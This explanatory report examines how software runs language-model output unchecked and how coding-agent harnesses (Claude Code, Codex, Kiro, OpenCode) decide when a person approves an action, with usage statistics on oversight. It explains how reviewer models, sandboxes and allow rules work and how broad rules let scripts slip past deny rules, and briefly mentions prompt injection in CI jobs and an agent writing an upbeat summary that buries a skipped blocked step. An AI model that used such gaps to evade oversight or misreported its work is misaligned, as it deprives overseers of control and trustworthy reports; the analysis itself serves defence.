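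LangChain, a popular library for building software on language models, had a vulnerability in its LLMMathChain component, which answered maths questions by having a model write code and then running it. The vulnerability became public in 2023, but the same mistake has recurred. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in Langroid, a framework for building agents. A model filled in a plan for searching some data, and Langroid evaluated the plan's calculation field as code. The designers of both frameworks treated the model's text as a calculation, although an outsider could influence what the model wrote.

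Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI systems, and five researchers examined each record by hand. They found 41 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit only with a model's involvement. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that a model had generated, and in another 7 it ran generated database queries. Three were in code that parses or routes a model's output, such as the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running models on servers. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical, the highest severity level.

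The flaws are also hard to repair. Ma and colleagues tested repair agents on them, using models such as GPT-5.2-Codex, which is now well behind the best available. On average, 72.3% of the agents' patches passed the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. That is unsurprising when users want the software to run the model's text.

SQL, the language programs use to query databases, raises a similar problem when a model writes it. A company might let its staff ask "How many orders were late in May?", with a model writing the query and a program running it automatically. The developer expects a `SELECT`, which reads data, but the database will also accept a `DELETE` if the program's account has permission to delete data. In an OWASP example, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table in a database, and the tables are deleted unless something checks the model's query.

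### OWASP's guidance

OWASP uses the term "improper output handling" for passing a model's output to other software without enough validation or cleaning. The first case on its 2025 list is output that goes straight into a shell, `exec` or `eval`.

OWASP recommends seven measures. The most general is to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it sends to the functions behind an application. OWASP also advises developers to follow its existing standard for checking input, and to encode output for its destination so that a web browser, for example, displays code as text instead of running it. A browser setting can also restrict which scripts a page may run. For databases, OWASP recommends parameterized queries, in which the developer writes the query and leaves marked gaps for values. Finally, it recommends logging the model's output and watching for unusual patterns.

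Parameterized queries protect a database well if the model supplies only values, such as a customer's name or a date, but they offer little protection if the model writes the entire query, because the developer has no fixed text to insert values into. In that case, a database account that can only read the relevant tables is a better safeguard, because its limits apply to any query the model writes.

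None of the seven measures involves asking a person. OWASP covers human approval under a separate risk, excessive agency, in which software gives a model more power than it needs. The separation makes sense for a web application that handles thousands of replies an hour, since nobody could read them all. For a script on someone's laptop, the second version of the date example may be the simplest protection.

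OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks in August. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security company Invicti notes that the entry on output handling is now broader and includes terminals that interpret hidden control codes in a model's output. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. The rankings don't establish how common improper output handling is, because a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the weight and data on past incidents for only a quarter.

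### Scheduled jobs and build servers

A build server runs prepared jobs at fixed times or when something happens to a software project, such as a proposed change or a new bug report. A developer can add a job that starts a coding agent at 2 a.m. every night to look for outdated packages, and may be asleep when it runs.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched for such jobs in about 196,000 active public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The study looked for 12 named agents in the files that define jobs for GitHub's build service. About 3% of the projects (6,345) had used one at some point, and 4,598 still did in early October 2026. The share was 7.9% among projects less than a year old.

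More developers now start the agent with a plain command such as `claude -p` or `codex exec`. Their share of newly detected agent jobs rose from 7.3% in the second quarter of 2025 to 27.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share using ready-made components from AI companies fell from 73.9% to 42.1%.

Judging by their definitions, 38.4% of the jobs review proposed changes, 34.4% sort incoming reports, and only 5.7% mainly write code. Reviewing and sorting require the agent to read text from strangers, which may contain a prompt injection. Among jobs that start when someone posts a report or comment, 85% limit who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly state what the job's access token, a temporary key to the project, allows it to do. Scheduled and manually started jobs show the opposite pattern. Ogenrwot and colleagues also found 327 jobs with a trigger that can expose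 a project's secrets to changes proposed by outsiders. Only 55% of these jobs restricted who could trigger them.

A job that doesn't declare a safeguard may still have one, because it may inherit limits from the project's general settings. The counts are also approximate. When the researchers checked a sample of the shell commands that their software had flagged, they confirmed 82% as genuine. They also used keywords to pick out 200 job files that the software had passed over, and found agents in 11 of them.

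### When nobody can answer the prompt

When an action needs approval in headless mode, the harness must block the action, end the run, or carry on without approval. Current tools differ in which of these they do.

| Tool and setting | What happens to an action that would need approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, default headless run | The harness blocks it unless the developer approved it beforehand |
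| Claude Code, `dontAsk` mode | The harness blocks it |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A reviewer model decides, and repeated refusals end the run |
| OpenCode | The harness blocks it |
| Gemini CLI, "YOLO" mode | It runs |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | It runs, with a few exceptions |
| Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, default settings | It runs, because there is no approval step |

How much protection blocking gives depends on which actions need approval. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode's default rules allow almost everything inside the project folder and require approval only for cases such as files outside the folder and files that typically hold passwords. A headless run therefore blocks those actions and lets the rest through, including a command that deletes the project's logs. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is much stricter. It permits only file reads in the working folders, tools that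 someone has already approved, and some calls that an installed add-on can approve. Anthropic describes it as suited to locked-down build servers and scripts.

Blocking an action can also leave a job half finished. The model may try something else, or it may write a positive summary that mentions the skipped step only in the last line. A developer who keeps seeing the same refusal in the log can easily stop it by allowing more actions.

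Ending the run avoids some of this. According to Anthropic's account of building auto mode, Claude Code returns to the user in an interactive session after the reviewer model has refused too many actions. A headless run has no user, so Claude Code ends the process.

The argument for running all of a model's code without a human check is that the machine is disposable. Barbaste and colleagues describe Gemini CLI's YOLO mode as intended only for build servers and scripts, and Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated containers and virtual machines. If the build server deletes a fresh container after each job, much of the damage done inside it disappears too. The argument is weaker if the job has a token that can be used to change the real project.

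An agent can run under headless conditions even when a user is at the keyboard. Claude Code can start background agents, and when one attempts an action that would normally prompt the user for approval, the harness denies it.

In a headless run, a person sees none of the dangerous actions before they take effect. A strict harness may still block many of them, but no human checks them. The person decides what to allow earlier, when they write the allow rules, without seeing any particular command. Some rules also allow more than they appear to. For instance, a rule that lets an agent run a project's tests lets it run code, some of which the agent may have written itself.

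### How often does public code do this?

No study gives a reliable rate for how often software runs a model's output without a check. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) states that other components "often" use model output automatically, as shell commands or in database queries, but gives no rate. The 3% figure from Ogenrwot and colleagues covers only named agents on one company's build service, not scripts that run elsewhere.

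Dai and colleagues come closest to measuring the safeguards. In 148 of their 157 projects, commands the model chose could change the machine the agent runs on. Of these, 137 (92.6%) had some form of approval or authorisation control in their code, and 103 (69.6%) had some form of sandboxing. However, a control may be present in the code but switched off by default. The sample also includes only agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, so it is weak evidence about short scripts that nobody else has seen.

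Automated scans have the opposite weakness, as they flag almost everything. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) reports on a scanner that searched 67 agent projects for security-sensitive operations and found 23,866 candidates, spread across 65 of the projects. A candidate is only a place to investigate and may be safe.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found that 37% of the security advisories it studied combined manipulated prompts, poor output handling and the authority to execute something, but advisories only cover code in which someone has already found a fault. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites an early study in which 17 of 51 tested applications were vulnerable, 16 of them to attackers running code on their servers. A third is a worrying share, but the sample was small and the applications are now at least three years old.

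A useful estimate would require taking a random sample of programs that call a model and tracing where each reply goes. Even that would miss the private scripts on people's own machines, where lines like the date example are probably most common.

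## How do coding assistants decide when to ask first?

In the loop sketched earlier, `must_ask` stood for the rules that decide whether a permission prompt appears. In a commercial coding assistant, those rules come from several layers of settings. The user controls some, an employer may control others, and the company that makes the product sets the rest.

The harness checks a proposed command against stored rules and then against the session's permission mode. Depending on the result, it runs the command, asks the user to approve it, sends it to a reviewer model, or refuses it. Some products also skip the approval prompt for commands that stay inside a sandbox.

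### Deny, ask, allow

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user first, and an allow rule lets the action run without asking. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies `aws *`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, an employee can't make an exception by allowing `aws s3 ls`, which only lists files. This is inconvenient for the employee, but an administrator can rely on the deny list without reading everyone's allow rules.

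The harness splits a chain of commands before it applies the rules. An allow rule for `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, doesn't cover `npm test && git push`, because each part has to qualify separately. In Manual mode, the harness prompts the user if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, that it normally runs without a prompt, even if the user has set no rule for them. `find` is on the list except when it deletes. The log-file command from the earlier example uses `find` to delete, so it triggers a prompt in Manual mode even if the user has allowed every `find` command. Storing the command's exact text as a rule doesn't stop the prompt either, because the text contains an asterisk. The user has to approve the command every time or install a hook,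 a small program that answers the prompt in the user's place.

Rules like these match the text of a command, so a single rule may not cover every way to start a program. Anthropic warns that a deny rule isn't a security boundary around a program and recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold. A user-installed add-on, called a mod, can also approve a call that a deny rule would refuse, unless company settings or a Team or Enterprise login applies.

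### The session's mode

If no rule determines whether the agent must ask before acting, its mode does. In manual mode, the agent can read files in the project folder without asking, but it asks before most edits, commands and network requests.

Accept-edits mode also lets the agent change files in the project folder and run several file commands, including `rm`, which deletes files. In this mode, `rm -r logs` erases the whole log folder without a prompt, but `npm test` still prompts, as does the more careful `find` command that would have spared the recent logs. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who prefer to review changes afterwards. That works well for source code under version control, because the user can restore an earlier version, but many projects keep log files out of version control.

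Since June 2026, accept-edits mode has prompted the user before the agent writes to files that can run code later (Anthropic, 2026). One example is the startup file that a shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Without this prompt, permission to edit files would include permission to run commands later. An allow rule in a settings file can't turn the prompt off.

Plan mode moves the human check earlier. The model explores the project and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves it. If auto mode is available, one of the approval options also switches the session to it, so a user who approves the plan may not see any of the commands that follow.

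In auto mode, a reviewer model decides most of what Manual mode would have asked the user about. The harness still applies stored rules first, and edits inside the project folder mostly skip the reviewer. Read-only commands also skipped it until 23 September 2026, but they now wait for review in sessions where the reviewer runs on a server, according to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026). After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user. In a headless run, according to the September settings guide, it instead refuses the action and lets the model continue, whereas Anthropic's original design ended the run.

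Bypass mode runs nearly everything without asking, so allow rules have no effect, but deny rules still block actions. Anthropic requires the user to enable the mode when starting the program and to accept responsibility in a warning that appears only once. On Mac and Linux, the harness won't start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox.

A project's settings file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, which is a useful precaution because developers often download projects from strangers. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode doesn't work either, because the harness controls the setting.

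### The sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex relies more on the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the agent working in a sandbox that either allows only reading or also allows writing in the project's workspace. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. Codex requests approval before doing anything the sandbox doesn't permit, such as contacting a blocked website or editing a file outside the workspace. A setting determines whether the request goes to the user or to a reviewer model.

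With this design, a person decides in advance which folders and websites the agent may use, instead of judging each command. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), requires the sandbox, adds a development folder to it, lists the sites that Codex may contact and blocks a public text-sharing site. Unfamiliar sites require approval. Separate rules let a few commands, such as one for viewing proposed changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval.

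The log-file deletion would run without a request if the logs are in the workspace.

Claude Code has an optional sandbox, which Anthropic presents as an alternative to asking about each command. One of its settings runs sandboxed commands without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% internally.

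This is the company's own figure. Like OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use, it doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones, so it doesn't measure what share of dangerous actions a person still sees.

In its March 2026 account of building auto mode, Anthropic called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A developer whose sandbox keeps blocking downloads may well turn it off.

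### Three commands in five settings

Consider three commands that a coding agent might propose:

- `npm test` runs the project's tests.
- `python cleanup.py` runs a Python script.
- `git push origin --delete old-feature` deletes a branch, a separate line of work, from the server that a team shares.

With no stored rules, Claude Code would handle them as follows.

| Setting | Run the tests | Run a Python script | Delete a remote branch |
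|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Accept edits | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Manual with a sandbox that skips prompts | Runs, with a prompt if it contacts an unlisted site | Runs, with a prompt if it contacts an unlisted site | Prompt to contact the server, unless it is already on the allowed list |
| Auto | Reviewer model decides | Reviewer model decides | Reviewer model decides |
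| Bypass | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Manual mode treats all three actions the same way, although only the last, the deletion, is certain to change something that other people use. The sandbox distinguishes between them better because the deletion needs a network connection. However, its prompt is only about connecting to the server, so a developer who has already allowed that server for everyday work may get no prompt when the agent deletes something there.

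In auto mode, the reviewer is a model with written instructions, and its decisions depend on how it interprets the conversation. By default, it allows pushes to the project's own repository but blocks the deletion of shared resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It would therefore probably let the agent delete a branch if the user had said "delete the old-feature branch", but probably not if the user had only said "tidy up the repository".

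A developer who wants to see every such command can add an ask rule for `git push *`, which produces a prompt even in auto and bypass modes.

### Why allowing Python allows nearly anything

How much an allow rule permits depends on the program it names. `git log *` permits only the git command that displays a project's history. `python *` permits any Python program, because the text after `python` can be code or the name of a file that contains it.

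When the model proposes `python cleanup.py`, the harness compares that text with the rule and finds a match. The match doesn't depend on the contents of `cleanup.py`, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. The script could sort a list, delete the user's documents or start another program. It could also delete the remote branch in the table, although the user never allowed `git push`.

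A deny rule against reading a password file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. A sandbox that blocks access to the file would stop the script.

Anthropic describes rules that allow Python or Node, which runs JavaScript, as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command. OpenAI warns that broad rules for `python` or `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet, often remove the boundary its reviewer is meant to guard. It suggests naming a precise task instead, such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. The risk is greater in Codex because its allow rules can let a command run outside the sandbox as well as without approval.

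Claude Code suspends these broad rules in auto mode, along with rules that allow every shell command or any script run through a package manager. They take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. As a result, a developer with an old `python *` rule who switches to Manual mode to be careful gets less checking of Python scripts. The rule lets the scripts run without a prompt, whereas in auto mode a reviewer would have checked them.

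Narrow rules such as `npm test` still apply. They are much safer than broad rules such as `python *`, although the agent may have written some of the tests that `npm test` runs.

### How one approval becomes a standing one

Few people sit down to write a rule that allows a whole program. It is easier to create one from a prompt. When Claude Code asks about `npm test` in Manual mode, the user can choose from four answers:

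- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`
- Yes, and switch to auto mode
- No

Two of the three ways of agreeing also remove later prompts. The second answer saves an allow rule in a settings file at the root of the project, and the asterisk extends the rule to the same command with any options added. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that project, including other working copies on the same machine. The user reviewed only one command, but the harness will run later commands that match the rule without prompting again.

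Anthropic limits this. The option appears only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. If the user approves a chain of commands, the harness saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. The session limit is a sensible compromise, since the user probably still remembers what the agent is working on. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) shows an approval card from Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, with "Create allow rule" as a separate choice. That label makes it clearer that the user is changing a setting.

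Small details of the approval prompt also affect whether a person can properly check a command. Until 1 October 2026, a new prompt in Claude Code could cover the one the user was reading. Claude Code now shows the oldest prompt first and, when several are waiting, displays a count such as "2 of 5". Until 30 October, users could also approve a previously blocked call from the list of recent blocks when the terminal was too small to show the whole call. Claude Code no longer allows this.

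### What the products do by default

Coding assistants differ widely in their default behaviour. The table compares the defaults of Claude Code and Kiro with Codex's ordinary approval setup and two open-source harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined.

| Harness | What runs without a person | What goes to a person | Sandbox on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal and VS Code | Most actions, subject to a reviewer model | A few special cases, and actions after repeated blocks | Optional |
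| Codex, with approvals on | Anything the sandbox permits | Actions that would cross the boundary, unless the user has turned on a reviewer model | Part of the design |
| Kiro | Some actions, including any the user has allowed in advance | Many other actions | Optional |
| OpenCode | Almost everything in the project folder | Files outside the folder, files that typically hold passwords, and a third identical call in a row | None |
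| Pi | Everything | Nothing | None without an extension |

Kiro still asks more often than most of these assistants. Giri and Raina, who work on Kiro, give the example that when fixing a failing test, it would pause before running the tests, before editing the code and before rerunning the tests. Users complained, and many turned on its bypass mode, `trust-all-tools`.

In November 2026, Kiro introduced a reviewer model called "Approve for me". It adds a fourth kind of rule, "evaluate", to the usual allow, ask and deny. Once a user turns the feature on, Kiro evaluates any action that no other rule covers. The reviewer can approve the action, block it, or pass it to the user if it can't decide. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking the user.

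Kiro's reviewer is off by default and open only to paying users. Each review counts against the user's plan, which gives users a small reason to stay with `trust-all-tools`, which sends nothing to the reviewer. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for its own reviewer in August.

Assistants that "ask by default" can also differ widely in what they ask about. One Amazon employee praised the new feature because a task that used to produce 15 approval requests, "for basic things like `ls`", now produced none. Claude Code treats `ls` as read-only, so the same task could have produced far fewer prompts there even in Manual mode. Asking permission to list a folder's contents uses up the user's attention on an action that carries almost no risk.

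### How Claude Code's default changed in 2026

When Anthropic previewed auto mode in March 2026, Manual mode was still the default. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that a team's administrator had to approve the new mode before anyone could use it. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists it as a research preview. Team customers got it first, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to enable it with a flag before they could select it in the terminal.

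Auto mode then reached the individual Pro plan in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's release notes. In early June, customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services could turn it on too. It remained optional for all these users.

The switch on 14 August covered new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already set a different mode kept it, though some would be asked once about switching. Enterprise and API customers stayed on Manual for the time being so administrators could review the change.

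That delay lasted about six weeks. The changelog shows that Anthropic extended the new default on 25 September to interactive sessions that run through other companies' clouds or have usage reporting turned off, and on 28 September to terminal and VS Code sessions "on every plan and provider". According to Anthropic's current settings guide, this applies from version 2.1.283, so people with older versions may still start in Manual mode. A mode set by the user or the employer still overrides the default. On 29 September Anthropic moved some headless sessions to auto mode, but reversed that on 16 October.

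In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations changed over. Anthropic said it had tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers, and had used the findings to strengthen it across its products. But it noted that the safety data in the post covered only Claude Code. Results from coding sessions are weaker evidence about an assistant that handles email or calendars, because harmful actions there take different forms.

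Auto mode went from preview to default in about six months. By October, developers who wanted the prompts they had seen by default in March had to switch from auto to Manual, which takes one press of Shift+Tab in the terminal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they now have to remember to switch before the agent starts on one.

### Which actions still prompt in every mode?

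No action makes Anthropic's coding assistant ask the user in every mode. Anthropic publishes a list of actions that no mode approves automatically, but some modes refuse those actions or send them to the reviewer model instead of asking the user.

Most items on the list apply only if someone has requested the check. A person may have written an ask rule, an organisation may have marked one of its connected services as requiring approval, or the developer of an outside tool may have marked it as needing a response from the user. The list also includes Claude's own questions to the user and some messages between sessions. If the user has turned on a setting that blocks reading outside the project folder, commands that would read outside it also trigger a prompt, even in bypass mode.

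The main built-in protection covers deletions with potentially disastrous results. Claude Code gives special treatment to an `rm` command aimed at the whole disk, a top-level system folder, the user's home folder or the entire project. No allow rule can approve one. Here is what happens to a command that would delete the home folder:

| Mode | Result |
|---|---|
| Manual or accept edits | The harness asks the user |
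| Auto | The reviewer model decides |
| `dontAsk`, the strict mode for scripts | The harness refuses |
| Bypass, in a terminal | The harness asks the user |
| Bypass, in VS Code or the desktop app | The harness refuses and suggests rewriting the command |

Anthropic has recently changed how these prompts work. Since 23 September, a dangerous-deletion prompt in bypass or auto mode has waited two minutes for an answer. If none comes, the harness refuses the command and suggests a rewrite. VS Code and the desktop app have skipped the wait in bypass mode since 22 October. According to the changelog, both changes are meant to keep unattended sessions going. Refusing is the safe choice if nobody is watching, but a person at the keyboard may now have only two minutes to notice the question, or may never be asked. According to the current guide, users can also turn off this prompt in bypass mode.

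Codex reserves at least one decision for the user. When the agent wants to operate another application through its screen controls, the request for access goes directly to the user, even if a reviewer model handles all other requests.

In Claude Code, an ask rule is the most dependable way to have a person check a particular kind of action. The rule still prompts the user in auto mode and bypass mode, and in `dontAsk` mode the action is blocked. But the user has to anticipate the action, and the rule catches only commands written in a form it matches.

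## How often is a person asked at all?

A settings guide explains when a harness asks for approval, but only usage logs show how often it does. The companies that make coding assistants hold those logs and publish little from them. Anthropic has released the most. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models. Anthropic's August announcement of Claude Code's new default included data on users' settings from June. Giri and Raina have since reported on one week of sessions in the terminal version of Kiro.

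| Figure | Share of what | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% ran on full auto-approve | Interactive Claude Code sessions of people with fewer than 50 sessions | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Over 40% ran on full auto-approve | Interactive Claude Code sessions of people with about 750 sessions | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Anthropic, June 2026 |
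| 49.5% had made a shell allow rule by hand | Active users of Claude Code in the terminal | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| 62% had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | Claude Code users | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| 15.8% triggered a prompt | Tool calls in interactive Kiro terminal sessions | Giri and Raina, one week, published November 2026 |
| 13.4% started with all tools trusted | Interactive Kiro terminal sessions | Giri and Raina, one week, published November 2026 |

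The June data and the Kiro data both appeared in posts promoting a reviewer model, as evidence that users were tired of prompts. The figures may well be accurate, but the companies chose which ones to release, and outsiders can't check them against the logs.

### New users and experienced ones

The February figures cover people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Manual approval was the default then, so a session ran on full auto-approve only if someone had changed a setting. Anthropic's explanation is that people gradually come to trust the tool, though it adds that some may just be adjusting it to their taste.

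Another explanation is that heavy users may have disliked prompts from the start. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February averaged about five sessions a day. Lighter users didn't reach that many sessions, so the far end of Anthropic's curve includes only heavy users. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

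Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does in response to one message.) Anthropic concludes that these users still supervise Claude, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

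However, an interruption is a weak substitute for a prompt, because a command like the `find` deletion can finish before anyone has read it. Interruptions are also rare compared with actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user message set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. At that average, interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption for every 110 actions.

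In the February study, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons don't suggest that people were mostly stopping dangerous commands. Claude itself sorted the interruptions by reason.

Outside data show a similar interruption rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. These developers agreed to publish their sessions and tend to be early adopters, so they may not be typical either.

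Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and Anthropic found that it did so more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions can be useful, but unlike permission prompts, they depend on what the model writes.

### How many people have standing permissions?

By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written at least one shell allow rule by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python or Node, which permit nearly as much. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all active terminal users or only of those with a rule. The first reading seems more likely, and it would mean that almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. On the second reading, about a quarter of users had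 a broad rule. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines very different behaviour. A developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for a project's tests counts the same as one who works in bypass mode every day.

The best outside evidence on allow rules comes from UpGuard (2026), a security company that analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects in January. It found that 22.2% of the files allowed the file-deletion command `rm` with any arguments, and 19.7% allowed `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server. Python rules appeared in 14.5% and Node rules in 14.4%. Only 1.1% of the files contained any deny rule.

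UpGuard's rates for Python and Node are well below Anthropic's 43%, but UpGuard counts files, each covering one project, while Anthropic counts developers. A developer who allows Python in one project out of ten adds one such file out of ten to UpGuard's count, but is counted in full by Anthropic. The share was also rising between January and June. Developers normally keep these files out of public projects, so UpGuard could study only the files of those who hadn't.

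Neither source shows how often the rules took effect. A file may allow `rm` in a project where the agent never deletes anything.

### Why an average would be meaningless

Some of these figures count sessions, others count users and others count tool calls. Suppose a product has two users. Ana runs one long session in bypass mode, in which the agent makes 500 tool calls. Ben runs nine short sessions in Manual mode, each with 10 calls and 3 prompts. The company could then truthfully publish any of these figures:

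- 50% of users use bypass mode
- 10% of sessions run in bypass mode
- 85% of tool calls run in bypass mode
- 4.6% of tool calls trigger a prompt

All four describe the same two people. Averaging them would produce a number that described nothing.

The same problem affects Kiro's figures. The 15.8% appears to cover all interactive terminal sessions, including the 13.4% that started with every tool trusted and so had few or no prompts. If those sessions had no prompts and accounted for 13.4% of the calls, the rate in the remaining sessions was about 18%. If they were much longer and accounted for half of the calls, it was about 32%. Giri and Raina don't give the number of calls per session, so either rate is possible for users who left the prompts on.

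Anthropic's February and June figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall from 40% to 25%. The February study reports how often users at different levels of experience used full auto-approve, whereas the June data give the share of all interactive sessions that started in bypass mode. The other 75% of June sessions weren't necessarily all in Manual mode, because users could already choose accept-edits mode and many could choose auto mode.

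### Prompts that never existed and prompts that users turned off

In Kiro's sample, 84.2% of tool calls ran without an approval prompt. Many of those calls may have been harmless, because agents spend much of their time gathering information. Baumann and colleagues found that just over 45% of tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and project history. File reads, edits and text searches were the next most common.

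Product designers let many actions run without asking for approval, such as read-only commands in Claude Code and routine work inside Codex's sandbox. OpenCode is even more permissive, but Barbaste and colleagues found that its code also contains a second permission engine that denies actions by default. If the developers switched to that engine, the prompt rate could change sharply even if users wanted the same things as before.

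Some agents work without approval prompts during the main part of their work. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers instead of the developer's machine. A developer assigns it a reported problem, and the agent works on it alone and records its work in a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before adding it to the project. The agent's commands have already run before any such review.

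Users can also turn off prompts that the designers thought worth showing. Bypass mode, Kiro's `trust-all-tools` and broad allow rules remove these prompts for dangerous and harmless actions alike. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that without such permissions, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

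Another eight of the 115 respondents (7%) did not reach those questions because they said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Their products may never ask, or someone else may have turned the prompts off.

Giri and Raina don't separate these causes, so the 84.2% combines calls that Kiro never requires approval for with calls that users had allowed in advance. It doesn't measure the share of risky actions that escaped a person's attention.

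### What the new default does to older figures

All the Claude Code figures above predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. The auto-approve rates measured how many people had opted out of prompts, but a new user who changes nothing now sees few prompts. The old rates therefore almost certainly understate the current share of sessions in which nobody routinely approves actions.

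These figures may overstate the share of sessions in which nothing reviews the actions, because some people who would once have chosen bypass mode may now use auto mode instead. There seems to be no public breakdown of Claude Code sessions by mode since the change, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the 25% in bypass mode has fallen.

Figures from other products suggest how rarely a person sees an action once a reviewer model takes over:

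- OpenAI reports that Codex sessions with its reviewer switched on stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode.
- At Cursor, according to Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, about 7% of chats with the reviewer on lead to at least one interruption. Cursor has also made its reviewer the default for new users.
- In a one-week sample of Kiro's internal use, stored rules handled about 70% of actions and the reviewer model handled about 30%. The reviewer passed about 2% of its share to the user, which is 0.6% of all actions.

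The true figure for Kiro may be higher, since a stored rule can also require a prompt. Amazon's staff may also write better rules than the average customer. Even so, 0.6% is far below the 15.8% in Kiro's earlier sample. Cursor's 7% is not comparable with either, because a chat with one interruption and a chat with twenty count the same.

### Agents that other companies build

Many companies build their own agents that use Anthropic's models through its public API, an interface that lets one program use another. For the February study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

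Anthropic receives the model's input but can't see the rest of a customer's system, so it had Claude read each tool call, along with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and infer whether a person was involved. By this method, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

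The 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic's researchers checked the method and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages has plenty of human writing in its input, but none of those people are supervising it. At least 27% of the calls therefore seem to have had nobody involved at the time. A person may still have reviewed some of these agents' work later, in a part of the system that Anthropic couldn't see.

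Involvement is also a much looser standard than a human check. A person who is actively directing an agent is involved, even if the agent's harness never shows them an action before it runs.

The study found less human involvement in harder tasks. Claude detected it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic couldn't test the second because it doesn't know how experienced its API customers' users are.

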